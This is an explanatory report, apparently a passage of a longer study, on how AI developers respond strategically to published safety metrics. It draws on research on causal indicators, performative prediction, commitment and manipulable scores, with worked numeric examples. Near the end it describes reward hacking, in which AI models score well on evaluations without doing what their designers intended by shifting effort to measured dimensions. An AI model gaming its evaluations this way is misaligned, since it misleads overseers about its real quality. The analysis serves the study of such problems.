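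Miller and colleagues stress that causal modelling is possible. A regulator can run experiments or rely on engineering knowledge, which is enough to show that removing a flaw makes a system harder to exploit. It is less obvious whether other indicators cause safety. A large safety team might make a company safer, or safety-minded companies might just hire more safety staff. Plausible guesses about causes can be wrong. For example, Miller and colleagues cite evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality does not make them more productive.

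Milli and colleagues' finding about social burden, discussed in the previous section, depends on the assumption that looking more deserving takes more effort or money. Miller and colleagues prove that using data to construct a measure of the required effort or money that satisfies this assumption takes the same causal knowledge.

### Directing effort to the right activity

Even a regulator that knows which activity it wants may see only the results. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, illustrate this problem with a student who can study, cheat on a test or copy homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each of the test and homework marks, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test mark, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework mark. If only the test counts, the student will cheat. If the teacher adds the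 two marks together, the student will study, because an hour of studying raises both marks, for a total of 4 points, while an hour of cheating or copying adds only 3.

The general test is how much it would cost to fake everything that the desired activity produces. In this example, faking the results of one hour of study takes

2/3 + 2/3 = 1⅓ hours,

so some choice of weights will make studying worthwhile. If cheating and copying earned 5 points an hour, faking would take only 2/5 + 2/5 = 0.8 hours. The student could then match the results of studying with time to spare, and no rule that rewards higher marks could prevent it.

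Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any rule of this kind can induce the desired effort, a weighted sum of the indicators can too, and they give a fast algorithm for finding the weights. So in their model, a regulator gains nothing by replacing a simple public formula with a complicated one.

The metric in the first section does not meet this condition. Each point on its harmful-request test costs $500,000 to earn through real improvement and $10,000 to fake, so a developer can spend two cents to fake the test gains that a dollar of safety work would produce. To meet the condition, that dollar would also have to produce gains on the other indicators that cost at least 98 cents to fake. But those indicators are even cheaper to fake than the test, and no choice of weights can fix that. The regulator would need different indicators that general safety work improves together and that are expensive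 to fake separately.

The regulator can calculate any of this only if it knows how each activity affects each indicator. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume it does, and Miller and colleagues point out that this knowledge is itself causal.

### How responses change the regulator's data

When developers respond to a rule, their indicators change, and their outcomes may change too. *Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) examines how these two changes affect a rule's accuracy.

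If the rule uses only correlated indicators, their values change without any change in outcomes, so a given value no longer predicts the same outcome. A 60-page policy that once suggested a careful developer may now suggest only that the developer has lawyers. If the rule uses only causal indicators, the relationship between indicator and outcome can stay the same. In that case, a developer that has raised its repair rate from 50% to 80% is as likely to be safe as one that always fixed 80%, and only the number of developers at each level changes.

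This holds only if the indicator is independent of unobserved causes, which is doubtful here. A developer that fixed 80% of its flaws before the rule existed probably had managers who were careful about other things too. One that reaches 80% because of the rule may be safer than it was, but less safe than the developers that were already at 80%.

Horowitz and Rosenfeld tested several methods on real spam and card-fraud data, with simulated responses. In the spam test, they altered one feature so that raising it helped up to a point and did harm beyond it. A method that allowed for gaming but assumed fixed outcomes appeared to be 91% accurate but was actually 84% accurate, because the rule it produced led 7% of cases to change from good to bad. A method that allowed for both gaming and changes in outcomes was about 93% accurate. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by rewarding refusals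 without limit, if a model that refuses too much also refuses security staff who need its help.

Simulated responses are common in this field. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* notes that the field still needs a concrete setting in which to deploy these methods and compare them with others.

### When publishing helps the party that uses the rule

*Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) compares a secret rule with a public one in a model of hiring. The employer uses one causal feature, education, and one correlated feature, such as wearing glasses. Everyone knows about the causal feature, but applicants learn about the correlated one only if the employer publishes its rule.

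To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose a job pays $100,000 and half of its 100 applicants are talented. Without a degree, a talented worker produces $160,000 worth of output and an untalented one produces nothing. A degree adds $40,000 to either worker's output, and getting one costs a talented applicant $50,000 and an untalented one $120,000. Among the talented applicants, 80% happen to wear glasses, compared with 20% of the others.

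Under the secret rule, nobody gets a degree. A talented applicant already has an 80% chance of the job, so a degree could add at most 20 percentage points, worth $20,000. The employer hires the 50 applicants with glasses, of whom 40 are talented, and makes $1.4 million. If it publishes the rule, everyone buys glasses, so glasses no longer indicate talent. The talented applicants now need degrees to stand out, and the others won't pay $120,000 for a degree to get a $100,000 job. The employer hires 50 talented graduates and makes $5 million.

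The result depends on what a degree costs.

| Cost of a degree (talented / untalented) | Who gets one after publication | Profit under the secret rule | Profit under the public rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 / $120,000 | The talented | $1.4 million | $5 million |
| $50,000 / $90,000 | Everyone | $1.4 million | $2 million |
| $110,000 / $120,000 | Nobody | $1.4 million | $0 |

In the second row, the employer can no longer learn anything about talent from a degree, but publication is still beneficial because everyone becomes more productive. A safety regulator could likewise have a metric that no longer distinguishes between developers but makes all of them safer. That would be a success if the regulator's goal was to raise safety rather than to find out which developers are safe.

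Applicants don't always gain from transparency. In the first row, their total wages minus the cost of degrees fall from $5 million to $2.5 million. Wang and colleagues also find that a highly predictive correlated feature can be a reason to publish, because talented applicants who can rely on it have little incentive to invest in anything else.

They conclude that a good causal feature should be neither too easy nor too hard to improve, and easier to improve for those who deserve to pass. Repairs may not meet the last condition, since a careless developer with large revenues might afford them more easily than a careful small one. The model also assumes that nobody can fake the causal feature, but developers can fake repairs.

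### Learning causes from how developers respond

A regulator that doesn't know which indicators are causal may be able to find out by publishing a rule and watching what happens. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a university whose records show two predictors of success: school grades and the make of car an applicant's parents drive to visit day. If the university rewards grades, applicants study harder and do better once admitted, so grades still predict success. If it rewards cars, families rent expensive ones, and the link between cars and success weakens. The university can then give cars less weight in its next formula.

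In Bechavod and colleagues' model, the rule-setter publishes a weight for each indicator. Each party spends its budget on the indicator that earns the most points per unit spent. The rule-setter observes the outcomes, recalculates the weights that best fit all its data, and publishes them for the next group.

This process can get stuck. Suppose a unit of indicator A adds 1 to the outcome and a unit of B adds 2, but the first rule favours A. Everyone improves A, so the data reveal nothing about B. If the rule-setter then gives B no weight, nobody will ever try it. Bechavod and colleagues' solution is to look at all the formulas that fit the data equally well and choose one that puts a large weight on something untested. Eventually parties try every indicator, and the estimated weights approach the true ones. With *d* indicators and *T* parties, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to

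*d* √(*d* log *d* / *T*),

so halving it takes four times as many parties.

That is a problem when there are few developers. Suppose that rewarding repairs prevents two serious incidents per developer per year, but that the yearly change in incidents varies between developers with a standard deviation of 6 for unrelated reasons. With nine developers, the average change has a standard error of 6/√9 = 2, as large as the effect. Halving the standard error would take 36 developers. The regulator could wait for more years of data, but AI systems might change so much in the meantime that the early data no longer applies.

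It is even harder to tell which practices improve safety when developers copy one another. If they all lengthen their policies and fix more flaws in the same year, the regulator can't tell which change mattered. The regulator also has to observe safety outcomes, and the worst AI accidents may be too rare to provide enough data.

Deception is also a problem, because Bechavod and colleagues assume that changes are real, meaning that students study for the exam instead of cheating on it. If developers fake their repairs, incidents will not fall, and the regulator may wrongly conclude that repairs don't matter and drop a causal indicator.

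### The case for keeping correlated indicators

Using only causal indicators can exclude useful evidence. Some of the most important causes of safety, such as how managers react to an engineer's warning, may be impossible to observe, and correlated indicators may be the best available evidence of them. In Horowitz and Rosenfeld's experiments, a method that used only causal features became more accurate as it learned from people's responses, but it improved much less than their own method, which used all the features. The experiments simulated people's responses to both methods, so correlated indicators can remain useful even when people know about them.

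The comparison is not entirely fair, because the causal-only method also made no attempt to anticipate responses. Horowitz and Rosenfeld's method has to know which features are causal, though it tolerated mistakes. Accuracy fell slowly when they deliberately mislabelled some features, but sharply when they discarded those features instead.

*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) is more favourable to causal indicators. It finds that institutions using them can predict well after people adapt, and that the institutions' incentives then align with those of the people they judge. This is because adaptation doesn't change the mechanism linking causes to outcomes. But the result assumes a particular causal graph, and a regulator would have to check whether the causal graph for AI safety resembles it.

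Measuring only causes of safety would also rule out safety tests, because a high test score is an effect of having a safe model and does not make the model safer. But Miller and colleagues show that rewarding an effect can still lead to improvement if the easiest way to raise it involves changing the cause. In their example, *X* causes the outcome *Y*, *Y* causes *Z*, and the rule rewards only *Z*. People can raise *Z* directly or work on *X*. If working on one makes the other easier, they will do both. In one such case, *Z* rises by 1 and *Y* by 0.5. If the two activities compete, for instance because they need the same engineers, *Y* can fall by 0.5.

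A test whose items are drawn secretly from a large and varied pool may therefore lead developers to improve, even though it measures only a sign of safety. The scoring weights should still be public. Efthymiou and colleagues find that parties who are unsure of the rule put more effort into the indicators they expect to matter and feel sure about, which may not be the ones the regulator wants them to improve.

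## Theory: rules that remain accurate after developers respond

After a regulator publishes its weights, they will often stop fitting new data because developers respond to them. The regulator can refit the rule, publish it and repeat, but this process may never end. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because a public forecast can make itself wrong. In 1954, Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that there can be a forecast that remains right after people react to it, but they did not show how to find one efficiently.

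### Stable rules and the best committed rule

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, put the question in terms of data. Let *θ* be the rule, such as a benchmark or a set of weights, and let *D*(*θ*) be the data developers produce once *θ* is public. The loss ℓ(*Z*; *θ*) is the penalty for the rule's error on a single observation *Z*. The performative risk of a rule is its average loss on the data it brings about:

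PR(*θ*) = E[ℓ(*Z*; *θ*)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(*θ*).

The best committed rule, *θ*\*, has the lowest performative risk:

*θ*\* = the *θ* that minimises E[ℓ(*Z*; *θ*)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(*θ*).

A performatively stable rule, *θ*ₛ, is the best fit to the responses to that same rule:

*θ*ₛ = the *θ* that minimises E[ℓ(*Z*; *θ*)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(*θ*ₛ).

The formulas differ only in the data used to judge candidate rules. The regulator finds the best committed rule by judging each candidate on the responses that candidate would produce. It checks that a rule is stable by judging every candidate on the responses to the rule already in force. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compares a stable rule to a Nash equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can given what the other is doing. The best committed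 rule corresponds to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one side moves first and allows for the other's reply.

A regulator can check that a rule is stable by refitting it once, after developers have responded to it, and seeing whether the same rule comes back. Checking that a rule is the best one is much harder, because the regulator would have to know how developers would respond to every alternative.

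### When refitting settles down

In this example, a regulator sets each year's benchmark at the industry's average score from the year before. With no benchmark, the average is 10. Developers dislike falling short in public, so a benchmark of *b* raises the average to 10 + 0.5*b*. The table also shows a stronger response, which raises the average to 10 + 1.2*b*.

| Year | Benchmark with a factor of 0.5 | Benchmark with a factor of 1.2 |
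|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 53.7 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 74.4 |
| 6 | 19.7 | 99.3 |

With a factor of 0.5, the benchmark's distance from 20 halves every year, and 20 is stable because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. With a factor of 1.2, every increase in the benchmark raises the average by even more, so the benchmark grows without limit. If the scale stops at 100, the benchmark reaches 100 in the seventh year and stays there. It is then stable, but every developer scores 100, so readers can't learn anything about a developer from its score.

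Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this result using three quantities. Sensitivity, ε, is the most the data can move when the rule changes by one unit (0.5 or 1.2 in the example). Smoothness, β, is the most the slope of the loss can change when the data move by one unit. Strong convexity, γ, is the least curvature the loss can have, so when γ is high, the loss rises steeply as the rule moves away from the best fit.

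If two rules differ by one unit, the data they produce differ by at most ε. The slopes of the loss then differ by at most εβ, and the best-fitting rules by at most εβ/γ. Each refit therefore changes the rule by at most εβ/γ times as much as the previous refit did. The changes shrink towards zero, and refitting converges on a single stable rule, if

ε < γ/β.

The benchmark example uses squared error, (*Z* − *b*)², for which β and γ are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. An ε of 0.5 meets this condition, but 1.2 does not.

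Refitting can fail if any of the three conditions is missing. If the loss is linear, even a tiny response can make the rule alternate between extremes forever. Refitting can also fail when developers respond abruptly. Suppose a regulator publishes the probability that developers will skip a required test, and inspects all of them if that probability is 50% or more. If it forecasts 100%, it inspects everyone and nobody skips the test. It then refits the forecast to 0%, stops inspecting, and everyone skips. The forecast alternates between 100% and 0% and is completely wrong every year. A constant forecast of 50% would have a quarter of the squared error, but it isn't stable, because it also triggers inspections, so nobody skips and refitting would move the forecast to 0%. No stable forecast exists in this example, which is adapted from one by Perdomo and colleagues.

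Abrupt responses occur in practice wherever a decision depends on a cutoff, as it does when AI developers must reach a pass mark. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) cite public schools in Wisconsin, where pupils whose predicted score is below a cutoff get extra help, and the chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff.

When developers respond strongly, a regulator cannot easily find a stable rule by switching to another method. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding a stable rule to high precision can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows an efficient method. This holds even for squared error and linear responses. A regulator with one benchmark can still solve one equation, so the difficulty matters mainly for formulas with many weights.

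### Why a stable rule can be a bad one

Perdomo and colleagues also limit how far apart the stable rule and the best committed rule can be:

distance between *θ*\* and *θ*ₛ ≤ 2*L*ε/γ,

where *L* is the most the loss can change when an observation moves by one unit. If developers hardly respond, ε is small and a stable rule is nearly the best one.

In the benchmark example with a factor of 0.5, the two rules coincide at 20 if every developer responds equally. But some developers can probably raise their scores more easily than others. Say that each point of benchmark raises scores by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25 between developers. If *V* is the variance of scores without a benchmark, and the strength of a developer's response is unrelated to its original score, the average squared error is

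*V* + (0.25*b*)² + (10 − 0.5*b*)².

The stable benchmark is still 20, where the error is *V* + 25. The best benchmark to commit to is 16, where the error is *V* + 20, because a lower benchmark spreads developers' scores less. But at 16 the average score is 18, so a regulator looking at the data will always see an apparent reason to raise the benchmark.

The two benchmarks are 4 points apart. On a 100-point scale, *L* is 200, so the formula gives an upper bound of 2 × 200 × 0.5/2 = 100 points, which is already the largest distance the scale allows. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) note in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the bound is uninformative in many settings, and they construct cases in which the stable rule is the worst one available.

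One of their cases can be illustrated with inspections. A regulator spends *θ* days a year, from 0 to 10, inspecting a safety practice, and developers respond by putting 0.75*θ* units of effort into it. The benefit of the inspections is days times effort, and their cost is *θ*²/2. Each year the regulator takes the effort it observes as given and chooses the number of days that maximizes benefit minus cost, which equals the effort. Starting at 8 days, it sees 6 units of effort and cuts inspections to 6 days, then to 4.5, and eventually to almost none.

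At 8 days, the benefit was 8 × 6 = 48 and the cost was 32, for a net gain of 16. At 10 days, the net gain would have been 25. Zero days is the only stable choice, and its net gain is zero. The regulator ends up at zero days because it never counts the effort that its inspections cause.

Responses in this example are weak enough for refitting to converge, since ε is 0.75 and γ/β is 1. But the stable rule is the worst one whenever ε is more than half of γ/β. So when ε is between half of γ/β and γ/β, as it is here, refitting reliably leads the regulator to the worst rule.

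A stable forecast can also be correct on average but uninformative. Perdomo proves that forecasts can match the actual frequency of outcomes in every group, after people have reacted, and yet explain none of the variation in those outcomes. For example, suppose publishing a risk rating of *p* causes the true chance of an incident to become *p*, perhaps because worried staff leave a company with a bad rating. A rating of 50% would then be accurate, since half the companies that receive it would have incidents, but it wouldn't help anyone predict which half. A rating of 0% would be just as accurate, and no company would have an incident. A regulator that checks only whether its metric still fits the data could miss both that the metric is uninformative and that a different rating would lead to fewer incidents.

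### Committing to use less of the data

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, ask how much weight a decision-maker should give to data that people can game. In their model, developers would differ both in true safety and in gaming ability. The regulator publishes a weight *w*, and each developer reports

reported score = true safety + *w* × gaming ability.

The regulator then estimates true safety as *w* times the reported score, plus a constant. A larger *w* makes the estimate depend more on the score, but also gives developers more reason to distort it. The regulator loses information because developers differ in their ability to game the score. If they all had the same ability, the regulator could subtract the distortion.

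Frankel and Kartik work out the weights for a case in which true safety and gaming ability are unrelated and vary equally. For a weight of *w*, their formula then gives an average squared error of (1 − *w*)² + *w*⁴, as a share of the error from ignoring the score.

| How the regulator chooses the weight | Weight | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the score | 0 | 100% |
| Assumes that nobody will game it | 1 | 100% |
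| Refits until the weight is stable | 0.68 | 32% |
| Commits to the best weight | 0.59 | 29% |

Refitting greatly reduces the error here, although the weight swings from 1 to 0.5, 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73 before settling at 0.68. Commitment then reduces the error a little further.

A small cut below the stable weight of 0.68 helps because 0.68 is the best fit to the data it produces, and small deviations from a best fit add very little error. Lowering the weight to 0.65 adds 0.4 percentage points of error because the regulator underuses the score, but it also reduces gaming, which makes the score more accurate and removes 2 points of error. As the weight falls further, the error from underusing the score grows faster than the benefit from reduced gaming, and the two balance at 0.59.

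The gain from commitment depends on which developers game the metric. If gaming ability is unrelated to safety, the best committed weight is never more than about 21% below the stable one. If the least safe developers are also the best at gaming, the gain can be much larger. Frankel and Kartik find extreme examples where the stable rule is hardly better than ignoring the data and the best committed rule is almost perfect. AI developers could be closer to these examples if companies that neglect safety are also more willing to manipulate their scores.

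The advice to use less weight applies to pure gaming. Frankel and Kartik note that it can reverse when the decision-maker values the effort people put into raising the indicator. In the inspection example, the regulator should have spent more days than the refit suggested. A regulator choosing weights therefore again needs to distinguish causal indicators from correlated ones. It should generally give less weight than a refit would to an indicator that developers can fake, and may want to give more weight to one that they can raise only by becoming safer.

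### Stability by averaging over past years

The inspection forecast swung between 0% and 100% because the regulator used only the latest year's data. If the regulator published the average of all past outcomes, its forecasts would be 100%, 0%, 50%, 33%, 50%, 40%, 50%, 43% and so on, settling near 50%, the best forecast.

Farina and Perdomo prove a general result of this kind for "no-regret" methods, which update a rule repeatedly. Regret is the method's total loss minus the total loss of the best single rule in hindsight, and a no-regret method is one whose average regret per round shrinks to zero. They show that if a decision-maker uses such a method for *T* rounds and then draws a rule at random from the *T* rules it has used, the random mixture is stable to within

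regret after *T* rounds ÷ *T*.

No single rule would do better by more than this amount on the data the mixture produces. The proof requires no assumption about how people respond, so it covers cutoffs and very strong responses. It also extends to responses that depend on the whole history of published rules.

The theorem requires losses to have an upper limit. In the benchmark example with a factor of 1.2 and no maximum score, averaging over all past years only slows the growth, to 10, 22, 29 and 34. Averaging also doesn't remove the other weakness of stable rules, which is that they may not be the best ones. Farina and Perdomo list the question of when they are as an important open problem.

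### A yearly metric for ten developers

These theorems suit a company that can change its rule often and collect a lot of data each time, whereas an AI regulator might revise its metric once a year and observe about ten developers.

Refitting once a year is slow even when it converges. With a factor of 0.5, the benchmark is within half a point of 20 after five refits. With a factor of 0.9, the stable benchmark is 100, and a regulator starting from 10 would need 43 years to come within one point of it. Developers may also need time to respond. If only half of them adjust each year, the benchmark in the 0.5 case rises to 12.5, 14.4 and 15.8 instead of 15, 17.5 and 18.8. In their survey of the field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) conclude that gradual adaptation can make these methods impractically slow when the data must come from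 real use, and they know of no solution.

The guarantees for random mixtures are weak over such short periods. For one standard method, Farina and Perdomo's bound after ten rounds is 47% of an upper limit on how much the loss can differ between rules. Reducing the bound to 5% of that limit takes 900 rounds.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, have since found a much faster method. For a rule with *d* adjustable weights, the number of published versions it needs is roughly

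*d* × log(1/error).

With three weights and an error of 1%, that is about 14 versions, ignoring constants. With 37 weights, one for each indicator in the AI Safety Index, it is about 170. They also prove that in the worst case no method can do much better at this level of accuracy. Each version needs about 10,000 observations, again ignoring constants, or about 100 if the loss is strongly convex. A regulator with ten developers would not have that much data in a decade, though a social media platform might have it in a morning.

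Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic propose estimating how people respond and then choosing the rule that should perform best given those responses. This would avoid years of refitting, but it has the small-sample problem described in the previous section. If each of ten scores varies by 8 points from year to year for unrelated reasons, the change between two years' averages has a standard error of 3.6 points. Raising the benchmark from 10 to 15 would raise the average by 2.5 points with a factor of 0.5, and by 6 points with a factor of 1.2. After one revision, the regulator could not reliably tell whether the benchmark would stabilize or keep rising.

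The developers could also influence future benchmarks. One party's score hardly affects an average taken over thousands, but with ten developers, one that scores 10 points lower reduces next year's benchmark by 1 point. If all ten deliberately score 5 points lower, the benchmark falls by 5. The basic theory leaves this out because it assumes parties respond only to the current rule.

Refitting a set of weights is harder than refitting a benchmark because it also requires data on safety outcomes. As the previous section noted, these outcomes may be too rare to provide enough data. They can also take a long time to observe. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a lender may wait years to learn which borrowers default. The theory gives a regulator good reasons to distrust automatic refitting, but the regulator can't use it to predict how strongly AI developers will respond.

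### Whether a regulator can keep its commitment

Committing to a rule means keeping it even when later data seem to justify a change. In Frankel and Kartik's example, a regulator that has committed to a weight of 0.59 will find that 0.74 fits the resulting data best. If it switches after developers have reported, its error falls from 29% to 26%. But if developers expect the switch, they game the metric more, and the error at 0.74 rises to 37%.

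Political pressure would strengthen the temptation to give the score more weight. After a serious accident at a company with a low score, critics would ask why the regulator gave the score less weight than its own statisticians recommended. The regulator could correctly answer that the lower weight discourages gaming, but that might not persuade people at a public hearing.

Publishing the formula makes the commitment more credible because developers can recompute their scores and check whether the regulator applied the announced weights. A legislature could also write the weights into law or require several years' notice of any change.

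The longer the commitment lasts, the more likely changes in AI are to make the chosen weights wrong. Publishers of AI scorecards already revise their indicators between editions, as a later section describes. The expiry dates that Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco propose could be a reasonable compromise if the regulator does not change the formula before then. Developers would still have a reason to hold back in the years whose data will determine the next formula.

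Even a regulator that keeps its word doesn't control how others use the scores. Frankel and Kartik argue that a single college in a competitive market could not keep underusing test results, because its rivals would use them fully and choose better students. Investors, insurers and corporate customers are in the same position with published safety scores. If they give a score its full weight, developers will still have a strong reason to game it, whatever weight the regulator uses. The regulator could limit this by publishing its whole formula but only a pass or fail for each company. However, this would make it harder for outsiders to check that the regulator had applied the formula correctly.

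## Theory: what a fully public metric cannot reveal

A regulator that commits to the best possible rule will still misjudge some developers if gaming is cheaper for some than for others. This problem did not arise in the earlier threshold example because gaming cost every developer $1 million per point. With a pass worth $10 million, a threshold of 70 passed exactly the developers with true levels of 60 or more.

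Suppose instead that half the developers pay only $500,000 per point. They can gain 20 points, so a developer in this group with a true level of 50 now passes. To keep out all the unsafe developers in this group, the regulator would have to raise the threshold to 80. But the other developers can reach 80 only if their true level is at least 70, so the safe ones between 60 and 69 would fail.

To count the mistakes, imagine 200 developers, with one of each kind at every whole-number level from 0 to 99.

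| Published threshold | Unsafe developers that pass | Safe developers that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 10 | 0 |
| 75 | 5 | 5 |
| 80 | 0 | 10 |

Every threshold from 70 to 80 produces ten mistakes, so the regulator can only choose which kind to make.

### Safety or skill at gaming

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ in both their true level of the trait being measured and their ability to game the measure, so a high score can come from either. As the stakes rise, scores reveal more about gaming ability and less about true levels.

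In the threshold example, the range of true levels that the regulator misjudges is

(value of passing ÷ lower gaming cost) − (value of passing ÷ higher gaming cost).

That is 20 − 10 = 10 points. If passing were worth $20 million, the result would be 40 − 20 = 20 points, and the regulator would make twice as many mistakes.

The same thing happens when the regulator publishes a numerical score. Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, gives an equation for the weight that best fits the data after gaming. With one indicator, and with true safety and gaming ability unrelated and equally varied, it reduces to

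*b* = 1 / (1 + *s*²*b*²),

where *s* is how much developers care about the result. In this case *b* is also the share of the variation in true safety that the score explains, and 1 − *b* is the share of the variation in gaming ability that it explains.

| Stakes (*s*) | Variation in true safety explained | Variation in gaming ability explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 32% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 20% | 80% |

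At the highest stakes, the score mainly measures which developers are good at gaming it. Committing to a lower weight at those stakes only reduces the error in estimating safety from 80% to 77%.

Publishing the results can itself raise the stakes for developers. Frankel and Kartik find that showing people's actions to additional observers can leave the existing observers with worse information. A score designed for a regulator may therefore give the regulator less information once investors and customers use it too.

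As the previous section noted, the least safe AI developers may game the most. In their later paper, Frankel and Kartik suggest that online sellers who pay for fake reviews may also cut corners on their products, but that pupils with the best test coaching often have the best schooling too. AI developers could resemble the pupils if a large technical staff makes a company good at both safety and gaming.

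### What would relax this limit

As the previous section noted, observers can subtract the distortion when all developers are equally able to game a metric. This works only if scores have no maximum. A refusal rate cannot exceed 100%, and once every developer has reached it, subtracting the same amount from each score does not reveal how they differ.

If the regulator knew how easily each developer could game the metric, it could set a threshold of 80 for those that game it easily and 70 for the rest. That would separate safe developers from unsafe ones perfectly, but give skilled gamers a reason to pretend that gaming is hard for them. Hiding the rule may not help. Ball does not settle the effect of secrecy, but notes that people with different beliefs about a rule may distort their data by different amounts, which would make the score less accurate.

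Another approach is to remove the reason to game, as the random rule in an earlier section does. In *Falsification-proof non-market allocation mechanisms*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2026) work out the best rules under which nobody falsifies their data, and a condition under which no other rules do better. For the 200 developers, a random rule could raise the chance of passing steadily from zero at a score of 50 to 100% at 70, so that an extra point is worth no more than the $500,000 that gaming it costs the developers with the lowest gaming costs.

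This rule would still produce ten wrong verdicts on average, but every developer would show its true level. An observer could then tell all the developers apart by reading the scores instead of the verdicts. However, the rule works only if developers care about nothing but the verdict. If investors also reward high scores, developers would again benefit from gaming the metric.

### Adjusting the weights

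A regulator may be able to build a discount into a published score, even though it can't stop investors from giving the score its full weight. In Ball's model, an intermediary such as a credit-scoring company combines several indicators into one score and shows users only that score. The people being scored know the formula. Users make the best estimate they can from the score, so if the intermediary shrank every weight by the same proportion, users would scale the score back up.

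The intermediary can instead move weight between indicators. Ball finds that the best score generally gives some indicators less weight than would best fit the resulting data, and others more, so that the total is still right on average. An indicator should be underweighted this way if people differ greatly in their ability to game it, or if it is very accurate, because its large weight gives people more reason to game it.

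Suppose a safety score combines two indicators, A and B. Each equals true safety plus random noise that varies as much as safety does, but developers' ability to game it varies twice as much on B as on A. Ball's equations give these results.

| Arrangement | Weight on A | Weight on B | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users see both indicators | 0.34 | 0.28 | 37.7% |
| Users see only the total | 0.35 | 0.27 | 37.6% |
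| The decision-maker commits to its weights | 0.33 | 0.26 | 37.5% |

Without gaming, the error would be 33.3%. Gaming adds about four percentage points, and reweighting removes 0.1 of a point. Outsiders would lose the ability to check how the regulator calculated each score in exchange for that small gain. Ball's results show which way to adjust, but in a case like this a regulator would do better to look for indicators that are harder to game.

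### Effort the metric does not measure

A metric can misdirect developers even when nobody fakes anything. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that people rewarded for several tasks shift effort from hard-to-measure tasks to easy-to-measure ones. Wang and Huang (2026) apply this result to AI models in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They use "reward hacking" to mean that a model scores well in training or testing without doing what its designers wanted.

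In their model, quality has *N* dimensions, of which the evaluation covers only *K*. If *w* is the true importance of a dimension, *r* is its reward in the evaluation, and *λ* is how far the evaluation drives behaviour, the weight that the model effectively gives to each dimension is

*λr* + (1 − *λ*)*w* if the evaluation covers it, and

(1 − *λ*)*w* if it does not.

To apply the formula to a company, suppose a developer divides $10 million between teaching its model to refuse harmful requests, which the regulator measures, and protecting the model from theft, which it doesn't. The two areas are equally important, *r* and *w* are both 1, and the safety gained in each area grows with the square root of the spending on it.

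| Influence of the metric (*λ*) | Spending on refusals | Spending on theft protection | Change in measured safety | Change in total safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5 million | $5 million | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | $8 million | $2 million | +26% | −5% |
| 0.9 | $9.9 million | $0.1 million | +41% | −23% |

The refusals are real, and an auditor would find nothing wrong with them. An observer could correctly conclude that the developer had become better at refusing harmful requests, but not that it had become safer.

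Wang and Huang's Proposition 1 states that whenever an evaluation ignores some dimensions and has any influence at all, a model with a fixed budget never puts more than the ideal effort into the ignored dimensions, and its total quality is below the best it could achieve.

The assumption of a fixed budget is more realistic for an AI model, which has limited computing for each task, than for a company. A company may respond to a metric by spending more on safety. In the middle row of the table, raising the budget from $10 million to $11.1 million would restore total safety to its original level, although theft protection would still get only $2.2 million.

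Wang and Huang acknowledge that the problem is smaller when the same work improves both measured and unmeasured dimensions. The regulator could also reduce the problem by secretly choosing at random each year whether to test refusals or theft protection. If the two counted equally, the developer would have no reason to favour either. But the regulator can include in the draw only what it knows how to test.

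They doubt that a single overall score would solve the problem, because one number carries little information. But in their model, a score that rose with every dimension in proportion to its importance would cause no distortion. Total harm from incidents comes closer to such a score than a list of separate tests does, though the rarity of serious incidents is again a problem.

### Which results carry over to companies

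Proposition 1 restates an argument about people at work, so it also applies to companies, subject to the reservation about budgets. Wang and Huang's method for predicting distortion is more specific to AI. Their index for each dimension is its effective weight divided by its true importance. Researchers can often read the rewards from the program that scores a model, and they can estimate *λ* by running the model with and without evaluation. A regulator with a public formula also knows the rewards, but it can't estimate *λ* this way because it can't rerun a company's history without the metric.

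Even for AI models, the index is a less reliable guide than Wang and Huang suggest. They state that an index below 1 means too little effort. If the reward for refusals in the example fell from 1 to 0.9, with *λ* at 0.5, the index for refusals would be 0.95, but the developer would still spend $7.8 million on them, above the ideal $5 million, because the index for theft protection is even lower.

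Proposition 2 concerns AI models that use tools, such as a web browser or a payment system. Each tool adds a dimension to evaluate, and so does each pair of tools that can interact. If every pair interacts, ten tools create at least 10 + 45 = 55 dimensions, and 100 tools create at least 5,050. An evaluator that can run five checks per tool would cover at most 91% of the dimensions with ten tools and 10% with 100.

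The arithmetic holds only if a constant share of all pairs interacts. If each tool interacted with at most ten others, 100 tools would have no more than 500 interacting pairs, and five checks per tool could cover most of them.

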